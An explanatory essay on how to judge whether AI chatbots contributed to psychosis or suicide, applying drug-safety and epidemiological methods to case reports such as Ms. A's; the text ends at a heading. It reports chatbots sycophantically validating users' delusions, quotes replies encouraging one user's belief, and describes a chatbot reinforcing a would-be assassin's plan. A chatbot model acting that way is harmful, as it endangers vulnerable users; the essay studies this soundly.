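# Inferring Causal Contribution from Case Reports of Chatbot-Linked Harm

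## How harms linked to chatbots come to be reported

AI chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), and many turn to them for emotional support. Over the past few years, doctors, journalists, relatives and lawyers have described people who used a chatbot heavily and then suffered serious harm, most often a psychotic episode or suicide.

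In many of these accounts, somebody spends weeks or months talking with a chatbot, something terrible happens, and the conversation turns out to contain passages that look, in hindsight, like encouragement. The chatbot may have done damage, a person who was already falling ill may have talked to it a great deal because it was available at any hour, or two common things may have happened to the same person by coincidence. The methods for telling these possibilities apart come mostly from drug safety and epidemiology, which have long practice in reasoning from incomplete accounts.

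### Chatbots, sycophancy and psychosis

Modern chatbots run on large language models, neural networks with billions of adjustable parameters trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain that at every turn the model receives the whole exchange so far, together with hidden instructions from the company and sometimes stored information about the user, and generates a continuation. The user's own words therefore help to produce the reply. Companies also adjust the model after its initial training, often by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding the sort they prefer. Because people like to hear that they are right, this is probably the origin of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and validate their views.

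Psychosis is a clinically significant distortion of reality, which shows itself mainly in delusions and hallucinations. A delusion is a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not shift. Chatbot cases in the press and the journals feature delusions far more often than hallucinations, and writers have given them several names, of which "AI psychosis" is the most popular. None is a diagnosis. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list four different things that such a case may be:

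- a psychotic illness that would have come anyway and took its themes from the chatbot
- a psychosis that AI-related stress set off in a vulnerable person
- a strongly held odd idea that the chatbot reinforced, without psychosis
- a mood disorder, such as mania, with delusions about AI

They concede that existing reports cannot reliably separate the four. They still prefer the term "AI-induced psychosis", partly because it is precise about origins, but explain that they do not mean "induced" causally. Most readers will assume that it does mean the chatbot caused the psychosis. *Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint on how to monitor such harms, objects to the label for this reason. "AI-associated psychosis" is safer because it means only that psychosis emerged or worsened during intense chatbot use.

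### Five kinds of report

Clinicians write case reports about patients they have treated, and a good one includes a medical history, test results, a relative's account and the course of the illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to a London emergency department after a week of euphoria, racing thoughts and grandiose beliefs. He had slept about five hours in six nights. He had taken psilocybin (the active substance in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at the start of the week, and had spent much of the week telling ChatGPT about what he took to be a spiritual awakening. Shah and Morrin had his partner's account, his own later reflections and a full transcript of the discussion, but not of any other chats he may have had. They think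 the drugs are the more likely cause, and say they cannot determine whether, or how much, the chatbot contributed.

Few reports are this detailed, although psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, also had the chat logs of a woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the case of a 13-year-old girl in a few hundred words. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months. Aquilina writes that the chatbot's replies suggested she had supernatural powers, but quotes none of them, so readers can't check the summary. The girl also had a family history of mood disorder and probably a viral infection, and her eventual diagnosis was bipolar disorder.

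Journal editors and reviewers can question a clinician's reasoning, but they never meet the patient. They see a manuscript only if the patient reaches a psychiatric service, somebody there asks about chatbots, and the case seems new. Shah and Morrin present their case as one of the first of its kind, and Aquilina believes the girl's case is the first.

Most people learn of these harms from the news. Reporters rely on chat logs and on interviews with survivors, relatives, and experts who have usually not examined anyone involved. *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* (Stokel-Walker, 2025), a news analysis in the medical journal *BMJ*, covers the deaths of two American teenagers, Adam Raine and Sewell Seltzer III. It describes the chatbots' role as the parents' allegation, although its headline presents AI as the cause. Editors check stories before publication but seldom have the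 medical file. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review by Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), only one of 61 articles relied on police or medical documents. A story also needs someone willing to talk and an outcome grave enough to print, so the news leaves out heavy users who feel strange for a week and recover.

A legal complaint opens a lawsuit. Lawyers write it for a person seeking damages, as they did for Raine's parents in their case against OpenAI, and it may quote chat messages at greater length than any newspaper would. It is meant to set out facts that would make the company liable, so the lawyers have little reason to mention a long history of depression or messages in which the chatbot urged the user to get help. The company's lawyers, and eventually a court, test the allegations later, though some cases settle first.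 A complaint is filed only if a family is ready to sue and a lawyer thinks the case winnable. Once filed, it gives journalists names, a storyline and documents, which, as Chung and colleagues note, helps make the most extreme cases the most visible.

Some people report harm by filling in a survey, either for themselves or for a relative. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that chatbots harmed them, has collected accounts this way. Surveys are valuable because they can capture experiences that no doctor, reporter or judge ever heard about, but usually nobody compares the answers with medical records. Surveys about chatbot harm also select strongly for people who already believe that a chatbot caused harm, so if every respondent blames the chatbot, that agreement is a result of how they were recruited.

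Database entries are the reports furthest removed from the patient. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor that uses software to summarize news coverage and classify each event, so it includes only events that news outlets chose to cover. The OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits in the US* (2026) mentions worsening mental health, encouragement of self-harm and wrongful death suits, but describes no individual. Four months later, the OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Therapy Cause Harm to Patients in California* (2026) used "cause" instead of "linked to", based on coverage that was partly about a campaign for new legislation. The OECD attaches a notice that entries do not represent its official views.

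These sources also draw on one another, so the same case can be counted more than once. Stokel-Walker retells a *New York Times* story about Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness who became convinced, after more than 300 hours of conversation, that he had discovered a formula that could power a levitation beam. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe what is evidently the same case without naming him, citing a Canadian television report about his lawsuit. A reader who came across Brooks in a newspaper, a court filing and two medical journals could mistake him for four different people. Tong and colleagues base their list of delusional themes on a compilation of cases that came initially from outlets such as the *New York Times*, *Rolling Stone* and *Futurism*, and being cited in a medical journal does not make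 those reports clinical observations.

### Why the order of events is not enough

Epidemiologists call the suspected cause the exposure and the harm the outcome. A drug exposure has a name, a dose and dates, but "used ChatGPT" is about as vague as "took some medicine". Replies differ between products, versions of one product and individual conversations. Shah and Morrin's patient, for example, later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. A usable description of the exposure would therefore give the product, the model version, the amount of use and its timing. The outcome needs to be described just as carefully. Nobody can say whether the chatbot contributed to this man's mania, but there is better evidence that it contributed to a separate outcome, his refusal of treatment, because he cited its advice when he declined an antipsychotic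 in the emergency department.

A confounder is a factor that affects both the exposure and the outcome, and so can make them occur together even when neither causes the other. The man's drug use is a clear example, because it gave him a reason to talk to the chatbot (he called the conversations "post-psychedelic integration") and such drugs can cause mania on their own. Sleep loss is harder to classify. It can be a confounder, since sleepless people have more time to talk to a chatbot and sleeplessness can trigger psychosis in a vulnerable person. But Aquilina's patient recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot. If those conversations caused her sleep loss, then it is one of the ways the chatbot may have harmed her, and an analyst who treats it as a rival explanation will understate the chatbot's contribution.

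In reverse causation, the illness leads to the chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first psychotic episode and began treatment. Six weeks later he had improved little, and his parents reported that he now spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. If the family had sought help two months later, the record would have shown heavy chatbot use followed by a diagnosis of psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that an early illness may lead to chatbot use, which may then make the illness worse.

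The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in comparable people, regardless of exposure. Psychosis and suicide occurred long before chatbots existed. When half of a country's adults use chatbots, many of those who fall ill in any month will be users, even if chatbots are harmless. To find out whether there are more such cases than chance would produce, one needs a denominator, either the number of people exposed or the amount of use. Case reports do not provide one, but they can provide a signal, which is a pattern that justifies investigation without establishing a cause.

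### Adverse events and adverse reactions

Drug regulators apply this caution by distinguishing adverse events from adverse reactions. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in force since March 2026, defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence in a patient exposed to a medicine, whether or not the medicine contributed to it. An adverse reaction is a harmful, unintended response for which a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. A broken leg a week after a patient starts a new tablet is an adverse event. Doctors have grounds to suspect an adverse reaction if the tablet is known to cause dizziness and the patient fell during a dizzy spell.

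In practice, the distinction between an event and a reaction is not always clear. When a doctor or patient reports an event unprompted, the guideline classes it as a reaction even if the reporter expressed no view about the cause, because reporting is taken to imply suspicion. This rule helps catch warnings early, but it also means that the number of "suspected reactions" in a drug database is a count of suspicions. Any chatbot reporting system copied from this one will have the same ambiguity.

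Under the guideline, a valid report needs only an event, a suspect product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. A statement that "a few patients experienced" something does not qualify until someone has followed it up, and a username alone does not prove that a real person exists. The OECD's summary about California would not qualify because it identifies no patient. Press stories and lawsuits can qualify, but the guideline recognises two problems that are acute for chatbots: reports can rise after publicity or litigation ("stimulated reporting"), and duplicates make signals harder to detect.

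### From thalidomide to chatbots

Drug safety came to rely on case reports because they had helped expose the harm caused by thalidomide. In December 1961 *The Lancet* printed a letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, who had seen severe limb defects in the babies of about one in five women who took the new drug for morning sickness. In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz also suspected the drug. He identified the riskiest period of pregnancy and compared how often the defect occurred among users with how often it would be expected in the general population. In his account for the James Lind Library, Jan Vandenbroucke writes that clinicians noticed the defect because it was visually striking and almost unheard of. Since it was so rare otherwise, even a few cases were strong evidence.

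Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 for doctors to report suspected side effects to the authorities. Patients and carers have been able to report since 2005, according to Testing Treatments, a guide to medical evidence for the general public. The World Health Organization started an international programme with ten countries in 1968. It had 178 members by November 2023, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Health.

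Chatbots have had no comparable reporting system. A survey of chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times (2025) relied on academic databases and the news because its compilers knew of no systematic monitoring. Part of the reason, Dohnány and colleagues point out, is that companies do not market general-purpose chatbots as medical products, so the rules for medical devices do not apply. They propose a central platform, modelled on the Yellow Card scheme, where users, teachers and therapists could report cases. In April 2026, the American Medical Association asked Congress for ongoing safety monitoring and adverse event reporting (MedCity News, 2026). *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a new discipline, "digital psychopathovigilance", that would record such harms without presuming their cause.

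There is a strong case for collecting reports, because an unrecorded warning cannot prompt an investigation. But chatbot reports carry much less information than McBride's thalidomide cases did, because psychosis and suicide are far more common than missing limbs and have many known causes. Someone still has to compare the reported cases with what would have happened without the chatbot, as Lenz did for thalidomide.

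That work has to address both general causation, which is whether chatbot use can cause this kind of harm in some people, and specific causation, which is whether it contributed to this harm in this person. The two are easy to confuse, and Shah and Morrin come close to doing so. They write that they cannot determine whether the chatbot contributed to their patient's condition, yet they also offer his case as a demonstration that chatbots may reinforce delusions. The transcript shows that the chatbot affirmed what he believed, but we can't tell from it whether he would have believed it any less firmly without the chatbot.

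## What it means to say that a chatbot contributed

Saying that a chatbot contributed to someone's psychosis means that with no chatbot, or a different one, the person would not have become ill, or would have become ill later or less severely. This alternative is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because the same person cannot live through the same weeks twice.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a particular case of disease as an earlier event, condition or characteristic that the disease needed in order to occur when it did, with other conditions fixed. Without it, the person would have stayed well or fallen ill later. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, suggest including severity by treating each stage of an illness as an outcome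 with its own date. A chatbot that did not affect when a delusion began, but made the patient need hospital care sooner, would then count as a cause of the later stage.

### The answer depends on the comparison

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) show in *The Probability of Causation* that a causal question is incomplete until someone names the alternative, which they call the "counterfactual foil". In their example, Ann takes two aspirins for her headache. If she had not, she might have taken nothing, three aspirins, or a different painkiller.

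Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe one patient in enough detail to consider several alternatives. Ms. A is the woman in San Francisco who believed she could communicate with her brother, who had died three years earlier. She was 26, worked in medicine, and took methylphenidate, a stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and spent another sleepless night trying to find out whether her brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace her real brother. It also listed traces he had left online, described "digital resurrection tools" as an emerging reality, and told her she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

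If the comparison is with her using no chatbot at all, Dawid and colleagues advise changing that exposure and leaving everything before it as it was, though later events may change as a result. The comparison therefore includes the sleep she had already lost on call, but it may not include the night she spent typing, since without the chatbot she might have gone to bed.

A comparison with a less sycophantic model is narrower because it keeps the sleepless night and changes only the chatbot's replies. That makes it the useful comparison for a company deciding how to redesign its product. Ms. A later moved to GPT-5 and found it "much harder to manipulate". This is one user's impression, but such an alternative was at least available.

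A web search could have turned up much of the same material about her brother's online life, but it would not have reassured her that she was sane. The chatbot made a difference compared with a search engine if that reassurance helped trigger her delusion, but not if the information alone was enough.

The comparison with a human confidant is harder to judge. Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots give way too readily when users challenge them, flatter too much, and may fail to push back where a person would. A user who dislikes the answers can also start over in a new conversation, which isn't possible with a sister. But the comparison only applies if Ms. A had someone to talk to in the middle of the night, and some confidants make matters worse. *Folie à deux*, the psychiatric term in Dohnány and colleagues' title, originally described two people reinforcing the same delusion.

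The chatbot could have contributed to the harm compared with a blunter model and still have made no difference compared with a credulous friend. If a case report concludes that "the chatbot contributed" without naming the alternative, readers will probably disagree about the conclusion because they are imagining different alternatives.

A causal claim also needs to specify the amount of exposure and the outcome carefully. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a woman who developed diabetes after taking 80 mg of the cholesterol drug Lipitor daily for three years. Did she develop it because she took 80 mg rather than 40 mg, or because she took the drug for three years rather than two? Each question has its own counterfactual. They also point out that everyone dies eventually, so no exposure can be the reason that a person died at all. A claim that a chatbot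 contributed to a suicide therefore has to be about when and how the person died.

### Several causes of one harm

Flicking a switch turns on a light only if there is also power, good wiring and a working bulb, though people usually credit the switch alone. Rothman and Greenland use this example to introduce the sufficient-component model. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease, and each condition is a component cause. The disease begins when the last component is present, which may be many years after the first. In another of their examples, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and years later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The old injury, the ice, the shoes, the wind and the lack of a handrail may all be component causes of the fracture.

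Ms. A had lost sleep, was taking a stimulant, was grieving, and was talking to a chatbot that validated her hopes. If these four things were just enough together to cause her psychotic episode, it would not have happened that night had any one of them been absent, so each was a cause. The model does not rank them, because all four were necessary. On this model, most heavy chatbot users never become psychotic because they lack the other components, so their good health is not evidence that the chatbot was harmless to her.

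It is unknown whether these four were a complete set. Pierre and colleagues also mention her existing mood disorder and a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking", and Rothman and Greenland concede that most components of a typical disease are unknown. Three months later she had a second episode while off her antipsychotic, back on the stimulant, short of sleep after air travel, and using GPT-5. The delusion about her brother returned, this time largely without encouragement from the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues take this as support for the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. It is some support, but the same illness can have more than one sufficient set of causes. The second episode may have occurred without much validation because stopping the antipsychotic had removed a protection.

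The percentage of an illness due to a chatbot and the percentage due to lack of sleep need not add up to 100. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. People who both smoke and drink have 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. If they didn't smoke, they would have 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they didn't drink, they would have 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The percentages overlap because some cases needed both. For the same reason, Dawid and colleagues recommend calling something "a cause" of an illness rather than "the cause". If a company shows that its user had not slept for days, it has identified another cause, but the chatbot may still have been one too.

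### Five roles a chatbot can play

In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous sorts cases by AI's role in a patient's delusions. It can be a catalyst that triggers symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, a co-author that encourages risky actions through a developing story, or the object of the delusion. These categories help describe patients, but for judging causation it is more useful to sort cases by what would have been different without the chatbot, which gives five possibilities.

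- The chatbot may start an illness that the person would otherwise never have had. Allan Brooks, the man with the levitation formula, is a candidate because he had no history of mental illness. But Pierre and colleagues warn that press accounts of such people may miss a vulnerability that a careful clinical history would have found.
- It may bring an illness forward. Aquilina's 13-year-old patient, who turned out to have bipolar disorder, might have fallen ill at 15 if she had never used a chatbot.
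- It may worsen an illness that already exists. Torous imagines a patient who is managing a diagnosed illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night and cuts them off from other people.
- It may supply the content of an illness without affecting its course. In another of Torous's examples, someone who is developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Take the chatbot away and the schizophrenia would probably still develop.
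- It may fail to prevent a harm. A user might describe a week of racing thoughts and no sleep, and the chatbot might carry on the conversation without mentioning a doctor.

A chatbot can play several of these roles in one case, because the roles concern different outcomes. Torous cites a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. According to court records, a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin and helped turn his plan into action. Even if he would have been just as ill without the chatbot, it may have contributed to the break-in.

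Torous wants clinicians to ask whether the AI was the catalyst, instead of "Is this AI psychosis or not?" He believes such cases are very rare. His question is clearer than the one it replaces, but he defines a catalyst in two ways. In one place it means that the patient had no history of psychosis, and in another that the patient was not likely to develop the illness. Someone who was likely to develop it anyway, but had a first episode two years early, meets only the first definition. Even with a single definition, the question would miss cases in which a chatbot turned a manageable illness into a long hospital stay.

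### Harm that would have come anyway

An outcome is overdetermined when something else would have produced it if the actual cause had been missing. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier at the Somme whom a machine-gun bullet kills ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet killed him, even though the shell would have done so anyway. The definition of a cause covers this case because it includes timing, and without the bullet he would have died ten seconds later. In the same way, if a chatbot brings on a psychosis in March that would otherwise have begun in June, the chatbot has contributed to it, even though a researcher counting cases in December would find no increase. How much this contribution matters depends on what the patient lost in those three months.

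Timing doesn't help if the alternative would have had the same effect at the same moment. Suppose that without the chatbot, Ms. A would have found the same encouragement on an online forum that night. Compared with that scenario, the chatbot made no difference, even though she actually read its replies. An analyst can get a different answer by comparing what happened with a night on which she had neither the chatbot nor the forum. A doctor explaining how her delusion formed would include the chatbot's replies in either case, but a regulator who wants to know whether restricting the chatbot would have protected her has to keep the forum in the comparison.

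Omissions can also be causes, as with Rothman and Greenland's missing handrail. Greenland and Robins note that when something prevents a disease, its absence logically acts as a cause. Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts and the chatbot offers no referral to human help. The omission contributed to later harm, relative to a chatbot that offers a referral, if the user would have acted on the referral and received help that worked in time. It made no difference relative to having no chatbot, since there would have been no referral in that case either. Preferring the first comparison assumes that the product ought to have offered a referral, which medical evidence alone cannot settle.

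After choosing a comparison, an analyst still has to decide how far to follow its consequences. Dawid and Musio give the example of American states that sued tobacco companies for hiding the dangers of smoking and sought to recover the extra cost to health services. If the companies had disclosed the dangers, people would have stopped smoking and lived longer, which might have cost the health services more. The claim seems to require a world in which people were healthier but lived no longer than they did. Dawid and Musio call such choices "a matter of imagination rather than science". Similarly, if a chatbot had given a user a hotline number after every gloomy remark, the user might have left for a product with fewer safeguards, and the analyst has to decide whether to include that possibility.

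### From groups to one person

In 2014, more than 3,000 women sued Pfizer, claiming that Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. As Dawid and Musio recount, they had to establish both general causation (that the drug can cause diabetes) and specific causation (that it had caused theirs). The court held that general causation was unproven at doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg but worth considering at 80 mg, and it found specific causation unproven in the two test cases. The claim that chatbots can cause psychosis is less precise than the claim about Lipitor, which concerned a single drug at known doses.

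Statisticians draw a related distinction between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. Before taking an aspirin for a headache, Ann wants to know whether it will help, which is a question about the effects of a cause. Dawid and colleagues suppose that in a large trial, 30% of people like her recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. These figures give her the information she needs. After she has taken the aspirin and recovered, she may ask whether it was responsible, which is a question about the cause of an effect. She already knows that she took the pill and that the headache went away, so only the connection between them remains uncertain.

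Parents deciding whether to let a child use a companion chatbot are in Ann's first position, while parents whose child has already been in hospital are in her second, as are most readers of case reports. Even an excellent trial would answer the second group's question only indirectly.

### The probability of causation

The usual way to apply group data to one person is to calculate the probability of causation, which is the probability that someone who was exposed and fell ill would not have fallen ill without the exposure. Let R₁ be the risk of illness among exposed people over some period, and R₀ the risk the same people would have had without the exposure. The relative risk, RR, is R₁/R₀. If the exposure never protects anyone, a share R₀ of the exposed people would have fallen ill anyway, and a further share R₁ − R₀ fall ill only because of the exposure. The probability that a randomly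 chosen case among the exposed belongs to the second group is therefore (R₁ − R₀)/R₁, and dividing top and bottom by R₀ gives (RR − 1)/RR.

The figures below assume a risk of 10 per 100,000 without the exposure. They are invented, and none is an estimate for chatbots.

| Relative risk | Cases per 100,000 exposed | Excess cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
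| 5 | 50 | 40 | 80% |

A relative risk above 2 gives a probability above 50%, which is why courts have often treated 2 as a threshold.

The formula assumes, among other things, that there is no confounding, so that exposed people would have had the same rate of cases as unexposed people if they had not been exposed. This is doubtful for chatbots, since people who are already becoming ill may use them more. Suppose heavy users have 50 cases per 100,000 and non-users have 10. The relative risk is 5, and the formula gives a probability of causation of 80%. But if the heavy users would have had 40 cases per 100,000 even without chatbots, only 10 of their 50 cases are excess, and the probability is 20%.

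The formula also assumes that the person resembles the group that supplied the figures. A relative risk for all adults may be badly wrong for a bereaved woman on stimulants who hasn't slept. An analyst who knows about such characteristics should use figures for people who share them, if any exist. The formula further assumes that the exposure never prevents the outcome, and that cases the exposure only made happen earlier within the period don't count.

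### Why the formula gives a minimum

Greenland and Robins object to leaving out cases that the exposure only made happen earlier. They distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played some part. Etiologic cases include all the excess cases, plus any that the exposure contributed to but that would have occurred by that date anyway. In their main example, 24 people develop leukaemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation from a nuclear test, and 18 would have done so without it. The excess is 6 of the 24 cases, or 25%.

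If the radiation caused mutations in six people and had no effect on the other 18, it played a part in 25% of the cases. But it may have made every case occur five years sooner. Then all 24 people lose five healthy years, six of them fall ill within the 20 years instead of after, and the radiation played a part in every case. The counts are the same either way, so a bigger study would not distinguish the two possibilities. Only knowledge of how the exposure produces the disease could.

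This objection matters a great deal for psychosis, because hastening the illness is one of the most plausible effects a chatbot could have. If heavy use mainly hastened episodes in people who were going to have them anyway, a study with a long follow-up might find few excess cases even though chatbots had contributed to many. Greenland and Robins conclude that using the excess fraction as the probability of causation is biased against the person who sues. But they don't think the etiologic fraction is always the better measure, since it counts a loss of ten seconds the same as a loss of ten years. Where timing matters, they suggest estimating how much healthy life people lost.

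The formula also assumes that the exposure never prevents the outcome. For Ann's headache, the relative "risk" of recovery is 30/12, or 2.5, so the formula gives 60%. This assumes that the 12% who would recover without aspirin would also recover with it. No trial can check that, because nobody both takes the aspirin and goes without it. If aspirin prolonged the headaches of that 12%, all of the 30% who recovered with it would have recovered because of it. Dawid and colleagues therefore conclude only that the probability that aspirin caused Ann's recovery lies between 60% and 100%.

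More generally, without confounding, the probability of causation is at least 1 − 1/RR (the same formula rearranged), or zero if that is negative. Its upper limit is the probability of staying well without the exposure divided by the probability of falling ill with it, capped at 100%. For an outcome as rare as a first psychotic episode, the upper limit is 100% whatever the relative risk, while the lower limit is 17% for a relative risk of 1.2, 50% for 2, and 80% for 5. A relative risk above 2 therefore supports the claim that the exposure probably made the difference, but one below 2 doesn't refute it.

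In *Probabilities of Causation*, which dates from 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) combine experimental results with observations of what people choose for themselves to derive limits that allow for confounding. Their example is an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In the experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the simple formula gives 12.5%. Outside the experiment, 2 of every 1,000 patients who choose the drug die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who avoid it, which makes the drug look protective.

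Together, however, the two sets of figures imply that the probability of causation is 100%. The experiment indicates that 28 of those 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. Since 28 people who avoided the drug died, neither of the two users who died would have done so without it. The drug had looked safe because terminally ill patients stayed away from it. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers to get this result, and with chatbots the bias may well be in the opposite direction, but the example shows that neither kind of study can be relied on alone. Knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the limits further, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains.

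### Harms caused and harms prevented

The assumption that an exposure never protects anyone is reasonable for many toxic substances but not for chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users report feeling happier and having fewer suicidal thoughts, though confirming that the chatbot was responsible would require trials.

A company could truthfully claim that its chatbot reduces suicidal crises overall even if some families correctly attribute a crisis to it. Suppose that 100 people in a large group of users would have a suicidal crisis in a given year without the chatbot. The chatbot prevents 30 of these crises and causes 20 others, leaving 90. The relative risk is 0.9, so the lower limit on the probability of causation is zero and the chatbot appears mildly beneficial. Yet it caused 20 of the 90 crises that occurred, or 22%.

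Case reports record only the harm. The 20 crises may lead to hospital notes, news stories and lawsuits, but the 30 people whose crises never happened have nothing to report and may not know they were ever at risk. Even a large collection of genuine harms therefore can't show that a product does more harm than good.

The net effect also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. If the company could have released a more cautious version that prevented the same 30 crises and caused only five, there would have been 75 crises in total with that version. The existing product would then lead to 10 fewer crises than having no chatbot, but 15 more than the cautious version.

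## Judging causation in a single case

Calculating a probability of causation requires a relative risk, which a psychiatrist with one patient does not have. Drug safety assessors often lack one too, so they work through a set of questions about the patient, such as whether the harm faded when the drug stopped and what else could explain it. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that counted 34 such methods by 2008. Two in frequent use are the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale. Both were designed for medicines, so some of their questions fit chatbots badly and a few do not apply at all.

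### Stopping and restarting

Dechallenge means stopping the suspected drug to see whether the harm recedes, and rechallenge means giving it again to see whether the harm returns. If a rash fades within days of stopping an antibiotic and comes back within days of restarting it, coincidence is unlikely, provided nothing else changed at those times. The patient is compared only with themselves, so differences between people can't explain the result.

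Both tests are harder to interpret when the suspected cause is a chatbot. A drug leaves the body at a known rate, so doctors know roughly when to expect improvement. A belief formed while talking to a chatbot may outlast the conversation by months, so a delusion that persists after the chats stop is only weak evidence that the chatbot didn't contribute. Recovery is also ambiguous, because a person with acute psychosis usually gets medication, sleep and supervision in the same week that they lose their phone. A doctor couldn't ethically hand the chatbot back to see whether the psychosis returns, so rechallenge happens only when patients go back to it by themselves, often when other things in their lives are also changing.

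### The WHO-UMC categories

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden developed its system in consultation with the World Health Organization's international drug monitoring programme. The UMC's *Clinical assessment* describes the system as a practical tool for single case reports, and adds that a signal typically requires more than one report. Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024) give the criteria for the higher of the system's six categories in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, and *The West Africa Lassa fever Consortium pre-positioned protocol*, a plan for a drug trial, covers the rest.

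- Certain: the timing is plausible, disease or other drugs cannot explain the event, and the response to withdrawal makes pharmacological or pathological sense. The event is also a specific, objective disorder or a recognised effect of the drug, and rechallenge, if necessary, was satisfactory.
- Probable or likely: the timing is reasonable, disease or other drugs are unlikely explanations, and the response to withdrawal is clinically reasonable. Rechallenge is not required.
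- Possible: the timing is reasonable, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event. Information about withdrawal may be missing or unclear.
- Unlikely: the timing makes a connection improbable, though not impossible, and disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations.
- Conditional or unclassified: a proper assessment needs more data, or somebody is still examining them.
- Unassessable or unclassifiable: the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it.

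An assessor reads the case and decides which description fits best, without adding up points. Other explanations can be present in both "possible" and "unlikely" cases, so the main difference between them is timing. This makes "possible" very easy to meet for a product that people use every day, since almost any illness in a heavy user will follow some recent use.

Researchers have applied the system to treatments other than drugs. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, a review of clinical trials, counted a general bodily reaction as related in time if it occurred during or immediately after the procedure. Three months of nightly conversation lack the clear beginning and end of an acupuncture session, so a chatbot version of this timing rule would have to specify which conversations count.

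### A woman searching for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail about Ms. A, the woman in San Francisco, to try both methods on her case. Her records listed major depression and generalized anxiety as well as the attention disorder. She took methylphenidate for the attention disorder and also took venlafaxine, an antidepressant. She had never been manic or psychotic, and the report describes a family history of anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. She had worked with language models and understood how they operate, but she had never used a chatbot before the stretch on call when she lost so much sleep.

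At first she gave GPT-4o various tasks, some of them mundane. She also began looking for the digital version of her brother, a software engineer, that she said she was "supposed to find". Through the night she supplied details about him and urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy" to unlock more. It told her that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but as she grew more convinced, it also told her, "You're at the edge of something. The door didn't lock."

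When a psychiatric hospital admitted her, she was agitated and disorganized, spoke rapidly, jumped between ideas, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors withheld the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics. She improved on the third, cariprazine, with clonazepam at night as needed for sleep. After seven days she went home free of delusions. Her diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis," and bipolar disorder had not been ruled out.

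Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two medicines. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, which had moved to GPT-5. She named it Alfred, after Batman's butler, and had it act as a therapist. When she relapsed three months later, again short of sleep, she believed that she was communicating with her brother and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She went back on cariprazine and left hospital after three days.

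This case is "possible" on the WHO-UMC system. The timing is reasonable, but Pierre and colleagues think her admissions fit either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lost sleep and overactivity, and either could have arisen without a chatbot. They doubt the chatbot's role in the second episode, but after reading the logs of the first, they conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in her delusions. We cannot tell from the logs alone what she would have believed without it.

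### Scoring her first episode on the Naranjo scale

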